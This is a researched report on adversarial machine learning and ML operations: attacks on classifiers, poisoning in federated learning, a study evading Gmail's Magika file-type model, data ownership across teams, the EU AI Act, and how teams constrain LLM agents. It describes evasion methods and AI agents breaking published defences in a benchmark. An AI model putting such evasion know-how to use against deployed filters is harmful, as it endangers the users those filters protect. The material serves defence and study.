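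Defences also tend to protect less than their inventors report. Talluri describes a 2020 study that retested more than 50 defended models with stronger attacks. Accuracy under attack was lower than first reported for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points. A 2023 benchmark tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most effective kind, the models did worse than random guessing. A model trained to resist one kind of small change to its input may therefore fail to resist another.

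### Three cases from industry

Many research attacks compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would affect the model's error. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers seldom do. The paper, written by people from universities, Meta and the security company Norton, presents three cases from practice.

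Facebook's defence against spam has four layers. It looks first for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users. Only the last layer examines the content, using the kind of model that research papers usually attack. The automation check would probably catch someone who kept submitting altered images to see which got through before the content model did. A blocked spammer also can't easily tell which layer was responsible, which makes it hard to learn from failed attempts.

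Another case concerns phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 a security firm's detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and could not classify 9,174 of them with confidence. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector's image models. The tricks were simple, such as a blurred logo or a missing company name. The researchers couldn't rule out that attackers had used gradient calculations, but thought this unlikely because simple tricks were working. The other 4,500 pages were hard to classify because they looked unlike the detector's training data, for example because a site had a new logo.

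The phishing sample includes only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A skilled attacker would try to make the detector classify a phishing page as harmless with high confidence, and such a page would never have reached the analysts.

The remaining case is a 2021 competition in which contestants tried to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries to the detectors. Researchers often measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries, and by that measure the team with 320 did best. But that team had two people and finished on the last of the competition's 42 days, while one person working alone finished by day 12 with 608 queries. The team with 9,982 queries had probably automated most of the work. Elapsed time is also a rough measure of effort, since the winners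 deliberately waited to see how others did. Still, a few hundred carefully planned queries can take more human effort than thousands of automated ones.

### What the conference papers studied

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacking and defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning (neural networks with many layers), although many companies work with tabular data and simpler models. Most papers (63%) used images as test data, while only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, where companies face attackers every day. One paper in five included experiments on a real system.

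Each of these choices can be reasonable in a single paper, because image datasets are free and familiar, and few companies let outsiders examine their security systems. But a reader of all the papers would learn little about a bank's fraud model or a four-layer filter. The review stops at 2021, so the balance may have improved since.

### Counting the attacker's costs

Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include what an attack costs and what the attacker could gain, because these largely determine whether anyone will try it. More than a quarter of the 88 papers didn't mention economics. The previous section compared the cost of a defence with the chance of an attack, p, and the loss it would cause. Considering the attacker's profit can help a company estimate p.

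Suppose an attacker makes N attempts, each with a chance s of succeeding. A success is worth G, each attempt costs k, and developing the method costs F. The expected profit is

N × (s × G − k) − F

Suppose a successful attack is worth $200 and each attempt costs $10. A simple trick beats the detector 80% of the time and costs nothing to develop, while an advanced method beats it 90% of the time but costs $5,000 to develop. Over 100 attempts, the simple trick earns $15,000 after costs and the advanced method earns $12,000. A sensible attacker would use the simple trick, even though it works less often.

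Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in an online discussion that the paper quotes. He said that detectors already missed many attacks that were more common, and asked, "why prioritize this one?" He added that a criminal's main cost is building a tool that can produce many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not calculating the altered input.

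### What outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compares the access that research assumes with the access that companies give. Its survey, run between April and July 2023, covered 271 practitioners, about half of whom had models in production. To calculate gradients directly, an attacker needs both the model itself and a way to submit inputs, and only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both. Another 34.6% let outsiders submit inputs but not see the model. About a quarter of respondents gave outsiders no access to the model, its outputs or any of the data.

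An attacker without a copy of the model can still try to learn from its answers, but this may take many queries. The survey's results on query limits appear beside the number of queries that published attacks needed.

| Queries | Adversarial-example papers, out of 11 | Model-stealing papers, out of 40 | Respondents allowing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
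| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | – | 15.6% |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research concentrates on numbers of queries that are rare in practice. Few systems set limits at those numbers, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where there is no limit. According to the last three rows combined, about 24% of respondents' systems would allow that many queries. About 29% would allow an attack that needs only 100, so making attacks ten times more efficient would expose few extra systems unless it brought the number well below 100. For a company that allows unlimited queries, a cap is a simple precaution, although an attacker with many accounts could get around it.

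The mismatch is larger for poisoning. In 13 of 16 papers, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three, more. But 72% of respondents said that outsiders had no access to their training data. Still, about one in ten of these datasets came mostly (more than 75%) from public sources, where somebody could tamper with the data before the company collected them. Even then, an attacker who controls a few websites controls only a small part of the public data, so altering 10% of the total would usually be very hard.

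These answers come from an anonymous online survey, and about a fifth to a quarter of the answers to the questions on access are missing. Respondents could report only the routes into their systems that they knew about, so the real exposure may be higher, particularly since earlier interviews found that some engineers misunderstood what an attacker needs.

More recent work tested how much such assumptions matter in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model. Each device keeps its own data and sends a server only the resulting changes to the model, so someone who controls a device can send harmful changes. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that papers often let a fixed number of hostile devices take part in every round of training, whereas real servers pick devices at random. If a server picks 10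 of 100 devices, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% certain of having at least four in a round.

Chen and colleagues then repeated well-known attacks on images, text and tabular data under more realistic conditions. The results became less stable and depended more on the dataset. Several attacks that had looked reliable stopped working or damaged the model's ordinary performance, which might alert its owner. Seven of the nine industrial platforms they examined listed no defence against poisoning. These results make that omission look less careless, but they don't prove that the platforms are safe. An attacker who controls 10 of the 100 devices would still have at least one taking part in about two-thirds of rounds.

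### A research attack that worked on Gmail

Gmail checks attachments in stages, because running its most advanced scanners on every file would be slow and expensive. A quick check looks for known malware. A model called Magika then helps identify the file's type, so that a PDF, for instance, goes to a scanner designed for PDFs. Magika was more accurate than older methods on many types of file, but its developers had said openly that they hadn't designed it to resist attack.

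Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, altered malware so that Magika misidentified it and sent it to the wrong scanner. Changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases, and the altered malware could get through Gmail's whole system. The researchers worked at Google, had Gmail's permission and sent no malware to other users. They also developed a defence that Google has put into production. Against the defended model, a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds only 20% of the time.

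The Magika case is the best evidence here that the standard research setting can matter to a company. Few companies in the survey gave outsiders access to the model, but Google had published Magika and used the same version in Gmail, so anyone could study an exact copy. The case also makes Facebook's layers less reassuring. Several layers help if an attacker has to beat each one separately, but in Gmail one model's error could keep a file from reaching the right scanner.

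The Gmail study doesn't show that criminals were using this method. Nasr and colleagues say that very few known attackers have harmed a live system by calculating gradients. Their study also shows why limiting the size of the change is a poor fit for some problems. A large change to a photograph may alter the correct answer or alert a person, but malware that does the same damage when it runs is still malware, however many bytes the attacker has changed. The 50-byte figure is a useful measure of difficulty, but a real attacker can change more than 50 bytes.

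### Would anyone know about the attacks?

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. It held more than 1,600 reports, but only two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". The low numbers could mean that these attacks are rare, or that victims don't notice or report them.

*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to suspect that attacks are under-reported. A version with figures from June 2025 compares nine collections of AI incidents and weaknesses. Five rely on public information such as news stories and research papers, three accept direct submissions, and only one uses anonymous reports. A company that loses money because someone fooled its fraud model has little reason to tell a journalist. Some attacks have still become public, including ones that evaded malware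 detectors, copied models or manipulated search results.

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), the collection with anonymous reports, combines earlier reports with newly gathered ones but has only 32 incidents. Many happened because an organisation hadn't followed ordinary good practice in security and privacy. This supports companies that put passwords and access control first, although 32 incidents that people chose to report can't show how common each kind of attack is.

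Outsiders who find a weakness may also have trouble reporting it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 64% had a channel for reporting security problems, and 18% explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. It also found that reported AI incidents mostly concerned harmful content, while academic papers focused more on technical weaknesses. The study therefore supports both the suspicion that attacks go unreported and the complaint that researchers study the wrong attacks.

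The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that advanced attacks are rare, and it isn't evidence that they are common. Researchers could learn more by monitoring live systems for attacks over a long period, but Talluri found no such field study in a review of nine leading sources on robustness testing.

### When simple attacks stop working

Defenders of worst-case research can also accept that attackers prefer simple tricks but argue that they may switch methods once a company blocks those tricks. In the earlier example, suppose a better detector cuts the simple trick's success rate from 80% to 4%. Over 100 attempts, the attacker would now lose $200 with the simple trick but still earn $12,000 with the advanced method. The attacker would have a good reason to switch, and a company that had prepared only for the simple trick would be exposed.

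Blocking the simple trick would still help. It would reduce this attacker's profit by $3,000, and an attacker who planned only 25 attempts would give up, because the advanced method would lose $750. The advanced method could also become cheaper. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark in which AI agents tried to break published defences. One agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of tasks with real research code, and another succeeded on 21% of the tasks with real code. Newer models are much better at programming, so a lack of expertise is probably a smaller obstacle than it was then.

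A worst-case test can also cover attacks that are missing from a list of known attacks. If a model provably gives the right answer for every allowed change, it doesn't matter which of those changes an attacker discovers or how. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they object to assuming that a company should defend against such attackers first.

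But the guarantee covers only the changes the researcher allowed. A phishing page with a blurred logo or no company name can differ from the original by far more than 8/255, so a model that resists every change within that limit could still miss the page. Worst-case research prepares a company for stronger attackers only if it allows the kinds of change those attackers would make. For a malware filter, that means any change that leaves the malware working.

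Worst-case testing seems most worthwhile where outsiders can get a copy of the model and a successful attack is worth a lot, as with Gmail. If a company keeps its model private and its phishing filter still misses blurred logos, it would probably gain more by fixing that weakness first.

### Finding a tool that still works

Companies can test their models with free software, but much of it is no longer actively developed. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, found 28 such tools on GitHub. They counted a tool as active if somebody had changed its main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five were active, 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had made it read-only. The typical tool became inactive about three years after its first code appeared (the paper gives both 2.9 and 3.4 years).

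A popular tool may not be actively maintained. CleverHans, one of the best-known tools, had more than 6,400 "stars" from GitHub users but was inactive. An inactive tool may still work, and six of the 22 had changes earlier in 2025, but these tools depend on other software that keeps changing, such as the libraries engineers use to build models. An old tool may also contain only old attacks, so a model could pass its tests but fail against newer attacks, like the defended models that did worse when researchers retested them.

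About 89% of the attacks in the tools were adversarial examples, but the organisations interviewed in 2020 most often named poisoning as the attack that would affect them most. Only five of the 28 tools were mainly for traditional machine-learning models, so a bank that uses boosted trees has fewer tools to choose from than a company that classifies images.

Before relying on a tool, a company should check that the tool covers the attacks in its threat model and runs with its current software. Owotogbe and colleagues also recommend recording the exact version used for each test, because results may change between versions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is the obvious one to try first because it is active and supports more than 70 attacks. Even there, reported problems took an average of 173 days to close, so a company that needs the tests for a release should have an engineer who can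 repair the tool.

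## Who is responsible when data, model and product belong to different teams?

In a small company, one engineer may handle everything from the source data to the final decision. Larger companies usually divide this work, so the team that causes a fault may not be the team that sees its effects or the one that can repair it. Practitioners interviewed since 2019 report that teams rarely write down what they expect of one another, and that often nobody is responsible for the whole system.

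### One fault, four teams

A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 loan applications a week and approves 60% of them. The applications team runs the website and stores each applicant's yearly income in a table. The feature team divides the size of the loan by that income. The model team uses this ratio, among other features, to estimate the chance of default. The credit-policy team sets the highest chance of default the lender will accept, currently 20%.

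The applications team then launches a mobile form, which soon brings in 200 of the 1,000 applications. The form asks for monthly income and saves it in the existing column for yearly income. Someone who earns $36,000 a year appears to earn $3,000, so a $6,000 loan looks like two years' income instead of two months'. The model rates most mobile applicants as too risky. Only 20 of the 200 get a loan, when about 120 should, and total approvals fall from 600 a week to 500.

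| Team | What it sees | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | The form works and applications arrive | The launch went well |
| Features | The job finishes, with no missing or invalid values | The pipeline is healthy |
| Model | Average income is down 18% and risk scores are up | The form attracts poorer applicants |
| Credit policy | Approvals are down from 60% to 50% | The limit is too strict |

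Each conclusion is reasonable given what the team can see. The credit-policy team raises its limit to 25%, and approvals return to 600. But each week the lender still refuses 100 mobile applicants it would normally accept, and now lends to 100 website applicants it would normally refuse. If a loan counts as bad only after three months of missed payments, the lender makes about 1,300 of these riskier loans before the first one can count as bad. It never learns whether the mobile applicants it refused would have repaid.

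If someone then corrected the income column, mobile applicants would also face the looser limit, and approvals would jump to about 725 a week. Whoever repairs the column therefore needs to know that another team has changed the limit.

The Cloudflare outage described earlier also began with an unstated assumption. The query that built the feature file didn't specify a database, because whoever designed it assumed that only one would be visible. The permissions change, meant to improve security, made a second one visible. Cloudflare reports that an automated test detected trouble three minutes after the first errors. Engineers then spent time investigating a storage service that was showing symptoms, and stopped the bad files almost three hours after the errors began. Cloudflare's customers, at the end of the chain, couldn't see the file.

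### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021) collected cases like the lender's in *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*. They define a mismatch as a problem caused by someone's wrong assumption about part of a system, which shared information would have prevented. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, held 20 one-hour interviews, identified 140 mismatches and traced them to 232 missing pieces of information.

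Information about the trained model, including test cases and descriptions of its inputs and outputs, made up 36% of the total. Another 16% concerned the setting in which the model runs, and over half of that consisted of missing logs, user feedback or measurements from the live system. One data scientist had to investigate bad predictions but couldn't reproduce them without the original inputs.

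The researchers then asked 31 people, including 15 of the interviewees, how important it was to share each kind of information. Live measurements received the most "not important" ratings, although 25 of the 31 still rated them important or very important. Very few operations staff answered, which may explain the "not important" ratings. When the researchers asked interviewees to suggest operations staff, most couldn't identify any on their team.

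These figures can't show how many failures come from poor communication, because the researchers left out any problem that sharing information wouldn't have solved. They are more useful as a guide to what teams forget to tell each other.

Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations, most of them outside the largest technology companies, for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*. In most of these organisations, the team that built the model didn't collect or own the data. Model teams that used their company's own data had little bargaining power, and almost never got an agreement to receive data continuously in a set format and quality. Some were surprised when another team changed a table without telling them. One participant described tables with thousands of features and said of other teams, "They just dump features there."

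Responsibility was just as unclear after release. Some model teams thought their job ended when they delivered an accurate model, while several product teams tested the complete system haphazardly, if at all. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any telemetry, meaning measurements from the live product. In those organisations, the product or operations team owned the telemetry, and the model team couldn't always see it. The lender has the same problem, because one team has only the approval figures and another has only the drift alarm.

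### Data problems that surface years later

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google studied what happens when such problems go unnoticed. They use the term "data cascade" for harmful effects that start with a data problem and build up over time. Between May and July 2020, they interviewed 53 practitioners in India, the United States and four African countries. Participants worked in areas where mistakes can do serious harm, such as diagnosing disease, detecting landslides and predicting where poachers will strike.

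Data cascades had affected 92% of participants, and 45% reported two or more in a single project. The most common kind, reported by 55%, occurred when a system was used in the physical world. In one road-safety project, a slight movement of a camera could stop the model from detecting traffic violations. Models trained on clean eye scans failed when images had specks of dust on them. Cascades of this kind could take two or three years to appear. Practitioners had mostly relied on measures such as accuracy and F1, which can show that a system has got worse but not that the data are the cause.

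Poor documentation between organisations led to cascades for 21% of participants. One robotics project lost four months of medical data because the records lacked explanations and collaborators had restructured the data without understanding its context.

The 92% figure is not a failure rate for AI projects, because the interviews were about data problems, the definition of a cascade covers anything from wasted effort to harm to patients, and the researchers relied on what participants told them. But those accounts explain why it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a cascade. By the time a model fails, the people who collected its data may have moved on to other work, and may never have known what the data were for.

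### What had changed by 2026

The newest evidence comes from *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, September 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the practitioners worked on vehicles and other safety-critical systems, and the rest worked in telecoms, industrial automation, data services and large AI models.

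Teams were responsible for individual data sources, models or checks, but still nobody was responsible for the chain that connected them, so a defect could pass through several stages that each looked correct. This finding rests mainly on two participants' accounts, though it agrees closely with the earlier studies.

Faults have become harder to trace in some systems. Older driving software had separate parts for perceiving the road, planning a route and controlling the car, and engineers could check what passed between them. In newer designs, a single model can do all of this. One participant called this a "pixel to torque" problem, because when the car does something wrong, engineers can't easily tell whether the camera image, the training data or the model caused the error, and have to find out by experiment. The company may still have separate data and model teams, but engineers can no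 longer see in the software where one team's work ends.

Teams have also begun to use models to check data. One engineer's team trains a model on labelled driving scenes, runs it over all the data, and re-examines the scenes where its predictions differ most from the labels. This finds errors in datasets too large for people to inspect. But if the labellers consistently put faded lane markings in the wrong place, the model will learn to do the same, and comparing its predictions with the labels won't reveal the error. If the data team checks its labels against the model while the model team checks its model against those labels, neither team has an independent check.

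AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, have added another kind of data, the notes they can store from earlier work and use later. One participant described a coding agent that behaved strangely until someone cleared its corrupted memory. The fault wasn't in any source table, and no role in the organisations covered this kind of memory. Only three participants discussed agent memory in depth, so it is too early to say how common such faults are.

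Gopinath and colleagues argue that data problems now spread even in mature organisations because defects become hard to trace. That fits their interviews, but the contrast with the 2020 study may partly come from differences in who took part. The 2020 group included many start-ups building datasets from scratch for health and farming projects, while most of the 2026 group worked for organisations with established engineering practices. Neither study followed the same companies over time.

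### Do incentives favour new features over prevention?

Engineers often say that companies reward new features and neglect the work that prevents failures. There is a good economic reason to expect this when several teams share a system. Suppose the lender's applications team makes 20 changes a year, warning the other teams about each one takes three hours, and without the warnings one change would cause a fault that takes up 200 hours of the other teams' time. The warnings take 60 hours and save 200, so the company saves 140 hours overall. But the applications team spends the 60 hours and the other teams save the 200, so the applications team has a reason to skip the warnings even if everyone on it cares about quality.

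Prevention is also harder to show to a manager. A team can report the 200 new applications a week that its mobile form brings in, but the team that stops the form from corrupting the income column can report only that nothing went wrong.

The studies indicate that work on data has a lower standing than work on models. Participants told Sambasivan and colleagues that models brought publications, jobs and prestige, while improvements to data were hard to track and seldom rewarded. Some described pressure to move fast and clients who expected "magic", which led some practitioners to tune models to look good in demonstrations.

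In that study, "conflicting reward systems" caused cascades for 32% of participants, but this figure is little evidence of whether software teams prefer features to tests. The category mostly concerns nurses, farmers, wildlife patrollers and others who collected data on top of their normal work, often without adequate pay. One health worker had stopped bothering because the salary was the same however good the data were. Participants working in Africa reported such cascades much more often (8 of 14) than those in the United States (2 of 16).

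The interviews by Nahar and colleagues include two clear examples of a company putting other priorities first, but both come from one participant. This person couldn't get data from the company's data warehouse team because it was hard to measure what the project would add to "the bottom line". They also struggled to persuade a team lead to hire an engineer, and didn't want engineering to become the main part of their job. Lewis and colleagues recorded which information was missing but didn't measure motives. None of the four studies counted promotions, bonuses or the hours teams spent on features and on prevention.

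The claim is therefore plausible but largely unmeasured, and a lack of training may explain some of the same behaviour. Participants in the 2020 interviews said their courses had used clean, ready-made datasets and taught little about collecting or documenting data. Better rewards can also skew the data, as in a few projects where high payments led people to collect too many cases of one kind.

### Contracts, documents and owners

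Nahar and colleagues recommend that teams agree in writing on the data one supplies to another. Many engineers call this agreement a data contract. It typically lists the fields, their units and acceptable values, how often new data will arrive, and how much notice the supplier must give before changing anything. Software can then check some of these terms on every new batch.

For the lender, the most useful line in the contract would be "income: US dollars per year". The developer of the mobile form might have read it and noticed the problem before launch. An automatic rule that income must lie between $1,000 and $1 million would have missed the fault, because $3,000 falls within that range. A check that compared average income across the two forms would have found a twelvefold difference on the first day. Like the hand-written data rules discussed earlier, a contract depends on someone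 guessing which terms will matter.

Other proposals concern documentation. Lewis and colleagues want teams to describe their data, models and operating conditions in machine-readable files, so that a tool could, for example, compare live data with the recorded training distribution. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends documents for the whole system and each of its parts, with named owners who approve them and keep them up to date. It also recommends using terms that every role understands. This matters because, as Nahar and colleagues found, "performance" can mean accuracy to a data scientist and response time to a software engineer.

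Writing all this down takes time that teams may not have. One practitioner in the 2023 study said the software developers at their company had little time to help the machine-learning scientists, who outnumbered them four to one.

There is little evidence on how well these remedies work. Nahar and colleagues recommend contracts but didn't test them, and Lewis and colleagues had yet to validate their files in industry. The support comes mostly from individual cases:

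- An ocean-research team avoided throwing out a large, rare dataset because its field notes were detailed enough to record the time of a lunch break, which helped to explain a fault in the data.
- A health project that showed data collectors live indicators of quality reported better data afterwards.
- Model teams that could hire their own data suppliers were noticeably more satisfied. Even so, different labelling companies given the same vague specification produced very different labels.
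- Organisations that already had monitoring and live testing strongly endorsed them, but they may also have been better run in other ways.

Somewhat better evidence supports checks by the team that receives the data. GATE, the Meta system described earlier, predicted failures on real pipelines without needing contracts with the suppliers of thousands of features. After its outage, Cloudflare similarly decided to check files from its own systems as strictly as files from users. A receiving team can run these checks alone, so they are a better first step than a contract when that team has little bargaining power. The team still needs the supplier's help to find out why a batch looks wrong.

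Gopinath and colleagues suggest that companies assign responsibility for the whole chain from data to decision, as well as for each dataset. At the lender, one person could receive every notice of a changed form, feature, model or limit. When approvals fell, that person could trace the drop to the new mobile form within minutes by comparing approval rates, which were still 60% on the website but 10% on the mobile form.

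The idea is sensible, but the 2026 study didn't test it either. An owner also needs the authority to delay a harmful change or make another team fix one. Many of the model teams in the earlier interviews were already expected to make their models work but had no say over the data, so calling one of their members the owner would have changed little.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for high-risk systems, including many that assess people's credit. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately robust throughout their lifetime. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to collect and analyse data on how it performs after sale. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it too.

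The robustness duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it, partly because technical standards were late. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation's text, including the amended dates.

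| Duty | Stand-alone systems, such as credit assessment | AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (Article 15) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring by users (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

It is less clear when the provider's monitoring duty takes effect. The EU did not postpone Article 72, so the duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it probably has little practical effect before December 2027, because the EU postponed the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

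Systems already in use before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A private lender that releases its model in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years.

The Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with outside companies that supply models, tools or other components. These agreements must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Within the company, Article 17 requires the provider to set out the responsibilities of managers and staff, including for data management and monitoring after sale. Banks can meet much of this by following financial rules that already apply to them. The Act lets each company decide how to divide the work, so a lender could fully document the duties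 of four teams without making anyone responsible for comparing approvals on the two forms.

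## What changes when the model is a language model supplied by another company?

The four teams that shared responsibility for the lender's system in the previous section all worked for the same company. Many products now depend on a large language model that a supplier such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs on its own computers. A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. The product sends the model a prompt, which contains instructions and any material needed for the task, and gets a reply.

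A hypothetical online shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day by email. It sends each email to a supplier's model and asks for a short record of the order number, reason and amount, along with a polite answer to the customer. The shop's software reads the record and pays the refund. The shop can't see the supplier's training data, and it can't retrain the model to correct mistakes. The supplier can change the model or withdraw it. An order number is either right or wrong, but thousands of different answers to the customer would be acceptable, so the shop can't score an answer by comparing it with a stored one.

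### Which earlier remedies still work

| Remedy | With a supplier's language model |
|---|---|
| Retraining on a schedule | Mostly lost. The team rewrites the prompt or changes model instead |
| Testing for drift from the training data | Lost. The team can compare this month's inputs only with its own earlier ones |
| Estimating accuracy from confidence scores | Mostly lost for free text, which has no fixed list of answers |
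| Adding live failures to a validation set | Still works, but free text is harder to score |
| Staged deployment | Works for the team's own changes and for new versions it chooses to adopt |
| Falling back to an older model | Works until the supplier retires that model |
| Hand-written rules | Still work |
| Human review | Still works, and carries more of the load |

Some suppliers let customers train a model further on their own examples. But customers can't correct the original training data, and they have to repeat the extra training when the supplier replaces the underlying model.

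The remedies that still work when another company supplies the model are mostly the ones engineers already preferred. For example, a rule that blocks any refund larger than the original order works the same way whoever trained the model.

### How teams keep agents under control

Much of the evidence on current practice concerns agents, which are systems that use a language model to complete a task in a series of steps, such as looking up an order and then drafting a reply. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Their main results use only the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so each figure is based on a different set of responses, usually fewer than 86.

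| Finding | Share | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Takes at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 deployed systems in the survey |
| Takes fewer than 5 steps | 47% | The same 60 |
| People write the prompts, sometimes with a model's help | 79% | 53 deployed systems in the survey |
| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 deployed systems in the survey |
| Another language model judges outputs | 52% | The same 31 |
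| Uses a model without further training | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |
| Has no benchmark (a set of test tasks with expected answers) | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

The 74% is the share of teams that used human evaluation. The paper's summary describes these teams as depending "primarily" on it, but respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't show how many relied on it most. With 31 answers, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points even if the sample were random. It wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through professional networks, an online course and events for people who build agents.

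The interviews explain the figures better than the survey does. Sixteen of the 20 teams had laid out their agent's tasks in advance. One agent, which handled insurance approvals, always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical need, then identified risks. The model had some freedom within each task but couldn't change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the system where mistakes do no damage.

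Teams also limited what an agent could do. One agent investigated faults in live services and wrote reports, but engineers made the repairs. Slightly over half of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, who could spot a mistake before it reached a customer. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams make agents reliable through the design of the system around the model, and the interviews support this. These designs closely resemble the fallbacks, filters and staged releases that engineers described in 2021 and 2022.

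A simple calculation shows why a limit on steps helps. If each step succeeds with probability p and any failure ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability

pⁿ

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 10-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step task 37%. The decline is usually less steep for real agents, which can notice and correct some of their errors. Still, a person who checks after ten steps can stop an early mistake from affecting the next ninety. Teams also gave other reasons for their limits, including response time.

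Prototypes and research systems in the full survey were allowed more steps than deployed ones. Pan and colleagues take this to mean that teams experiment freely at first and tighten the limits for deployment, but cautious designs may also be more likely to reach production. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't follow the same systems over time.

Teams were reluctant to train models further because, interviewees said, the training took a lot of work and had to be redone, at a cost, whenever the model changed. Revising a prompt is much cheaper. A method from research may therefore improve test results and still not be worth the expense for a product that will change models within a year.

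### Scoring answers that have no single right version

In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) studied people who build software-engineering agents, which write, test and repair code. They interviewed 20 practitioners from 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 others. Eighteen of the interviewees said they had no trustworthy way to tell whether an agent's output was good.

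The interviewees gave several reasons why running code isn't enough to evaluate it. Teams judged agents by whatever tests already existed, and a solution could fail an old test even if it was better than the one the test's author had in mind. Code that passes its tests may also still be insecure or hard to maintain. One participant said public benchmarks lost their value within about three months because developers had begun to optimise for them.

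Scores were also unstable: one participant got different results from two runs of the same agent. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the agent has a 70% chance of completing each. Two runs of the unchanged agent will then differ by five points or more about half the time, so a rise from 68% to 73% after a prompt edit is weak evidence that the edit helped. Running every task ten times would cut the typical difference from about 6.5 points to 2, but it would cost ten times as much, and participants already found frequent tests too expensive.

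Somebody has to judge the quality of text such as the shop's replies to customers. In two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, a second language model rated its confidence in each reply. Experts then read the replies with low ratings, plus a random sample of the rest.

The random sample serves much the same purpose as the control groups described earlier. Suppose the shop's experts read the 100 lowest-rated of a day's 1,000 replies and find 35 bad ones. They also read 90 of the other 900, chosen at random, and find two. Each of those 90 represents ten replies, so the 900 contain about 20 bad ones, and the day's total is about 55. An estimate based on two bad replies is very rough, but a few weeks of samples would make it useful. A judging model can miss the same mistakes that the first model makes, and its supplier can change it too.

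Lyu and colleagues found that some teams decide how they will check a task before giving it to an agent, and 75% of survey respondents rated this practice effective. Some 78% rated it effective to judge the smallest parts that can be judged separately and use a language model only where no automatic check exists. At the shop, software can compare the order number and amount with the sales records, so people need to read only the wording. These ratings are practitioners' opinions, not measurements of whether teams with these habits built better agents. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees worked for large technology companies, which have more resources for testing than most.

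### When the supplier changes the model

Lyu and colleagues report that an agent can start to plan or use its tools differently when the supplier updates the model, even if the team hasn't changed its code, prompts or tools. They call this "change nothing, change everything", a counterpart to the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" problem described earlier. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds that suppliers also change safety policies and the systems that run the model without changing the address to which customers send requests.

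Even a better model can cause problems. Several teams had added rules and fixed sequences to make up for a weak model, and these then held back a stronger one. One participant said, "Today's design pattern may be tomorrow's anti-pattern." The Egypt rule from the earlier interviews is a small example of this, but an agent can have dozens of such rules and sequences, and a supplier's release can make many of them obsolete at once.

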